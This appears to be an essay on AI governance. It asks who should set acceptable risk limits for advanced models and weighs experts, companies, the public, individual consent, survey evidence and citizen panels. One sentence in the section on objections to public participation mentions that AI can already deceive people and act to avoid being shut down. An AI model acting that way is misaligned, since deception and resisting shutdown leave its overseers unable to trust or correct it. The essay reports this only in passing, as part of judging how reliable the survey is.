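AI companies could make comparison easier by agreeing on a common limit to how capable their models may be. They would then need a measure that works for all the models, and one candidate is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 10 equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

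But predicting text is only part of what makes a model capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. A company could use it to make its models much better at acting in the world while staying within a limit on predicting text.

A shared limit would still be an advance, because each company says it can't slow down unless the others do. A better measure of ability might also be harder to evade. But no measure can determine how much ability is too much, or which safeguards are good enough. If the companies decide that among themselves, the people exposed to the risk still have no say.

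### Four claims to authority

AI experts can estimate risks, work out what a precaution would cost and tell whether anybody could check compliance with a limit, but they can't work out from this knowledge alone how much risk is acceptable. A surgeon may know that an operation kills 2% of patients, but whether a particular patient should have it depends on what that patient wants from the rest of her life. In the same way, knowing how neural networks work doesn't help an AI researcher decide how many deaths a medical advance is worth. Fraser and Bello y Villarino have a similar worry about the bodies that write technical standards, whose members mostly come from the technology industry and have little experience with human rights.

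A company that has paid for a model can reasonably claim the right to keep it private, or to set a stricter limit on risk than the law does. But owning the model doesn't by itself entitle the company to expose other people to danger, just as owning a car doesn't entitle someone to choose their own speed limit. Commercial pressure isn't evidence that the public should accept more risk, either. In January 2023 Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted from AI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino grant that the old level may have been too cautious, but they object that Google changed it to avoid losing out to OpenAI.

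Letting companies choose their own limits and pay for any damage works for small accidents but not for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion builds a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 million a year. If a precaution costing $50 million a year removed the danger, society would be $950 million a year better off on average, but the company would be $40 million a year worse off.

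A limit on a widely used model applies to everyone. If criminals can use the model against anybody, two neighbours can't choose different levels of risk from it. They need a common decision, and a democratic one gives them an equal say. Orwat and colleagues argue that setting acceptable levels of risk is a choice about values that needs democratic legitimacy, and that the EU AI Act leaves too much of that choice to developers and standards bodies. Parliaments can let an agency set the numbers, as they do for reactors, provided that they can correct it. Children and foreigners still have no vote, and outvoted minorities still need rights that a court will enforce.

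Individual consent works best for risks that people can take separately. A dying patient may want to try a treatment that an AI model recommends, even if it has a 10% chance of killing her. If she understands the risk and nobody has pressured her, a stricter limit meant to protect everyone else is a poor reason to stop her. But consent can't settle whether to take a risk that people have to share, because any one person could veto it.

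Different groups have the strongest claim to make different decisions about risk. Experts should estimate the risk, and owners may be more cautious than the law requires. Individuals should decide about risks that fall only on themselves, and public authorities should set the upper limit on risks that people can't avoid. Companies currently set most of these limits for the most advanced models, although they have the weakest claim to do so.

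### What would the public accept?

Surveys give some idea of what people want, but they don't provide a threshold for acceptable risk. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop such AI, people most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies developing it in fourth place.

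The survey also asked about "superhuman" AI, which would greatly exceed the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Of the respondents, 64% thought that companies should never develop it, or should do so only after someone confirms that people can control it and make it safe. Only 16% wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Even so, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals.

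The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published the survey, and the wording may have affected the answers. Before the questions about superhuman AI, respondents read that supporters expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks", which is fairly even-handed. But they also read that many researchers believe superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which makes people more likely to want a pause.

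People also rated each policy separately, so they could support policies that conflict. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some must have supported both. In the whole sample, the most popular approaches included regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software, which are very different in practice.

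The survey is decent evidence that most Americans don't want AI companies to decide alone, but weak evidence for any particular policy. It doesn't show what level of risk people would accept, because they weren't asked. To find that out, researchers would have to describe the benefits as well as the risk, and express the same risk in more than one way. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year is about a 1% chance per decade, so someone who accepts the first but rejects the second hasn't yet formed a stable view.

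### Objections to public participation

Members of the public could set limits on AI without estimating the risk themselves, though many people doubt that they know enough. Juries decide whether the evidence against a defendant is strong enough for a conviction after experts have explained the DNA tests, and a randomly chosen group of citizens could similarly decide how much risk to accept. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who knew more about what AI can do were more worried about it, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main source of the public's caution. This evidence is weaker because the survey's test of knowledge partly measured awareness of AI's dangers. Knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down helped people get a high score.

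A more serious difficulty is that the people who turn up may not be typical. Large companies can pay staff to attend every meeting about a technical standard, while a charity for disabled jobseekers may not know that the meeting exists. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite research on EU standards that found barriers including lack of money, restrictive rules on who may take part, and little influence for those who do. Governments can reduce the problem by paying people to take part and choosing some of them at random. A random group of 100 citizens might still include nobody from a small minority that bears most of the risk, so the organisers would have to invite members of that minority separately.

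Participation also takes time, and a company may release several models while a citizens' panel is still meeting, which is a good reason not to ask the public about every model. A panel could instead consider the limit on acceptable risk every few years and leave experts to check individual models against it. The aviation regulator likewise had one limit for all types of aircraft, so it didn't need a new debate about acceptable danger for each type.

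Finally, a company or government can consult people and then ignore them. Ziosi and colleagues describe how organisations can turn what affected people tell them into decisions as an open problem. One remedy is to make the decision-maker publish the recommendation it received and explain any departure from it. If a panel recommended a risk limit of 1 in 1,000,000 and the regulator chose 1 in 10,000, the regulator would have to justify a risk 100 times higher, and voters and courts could judge its reasons.
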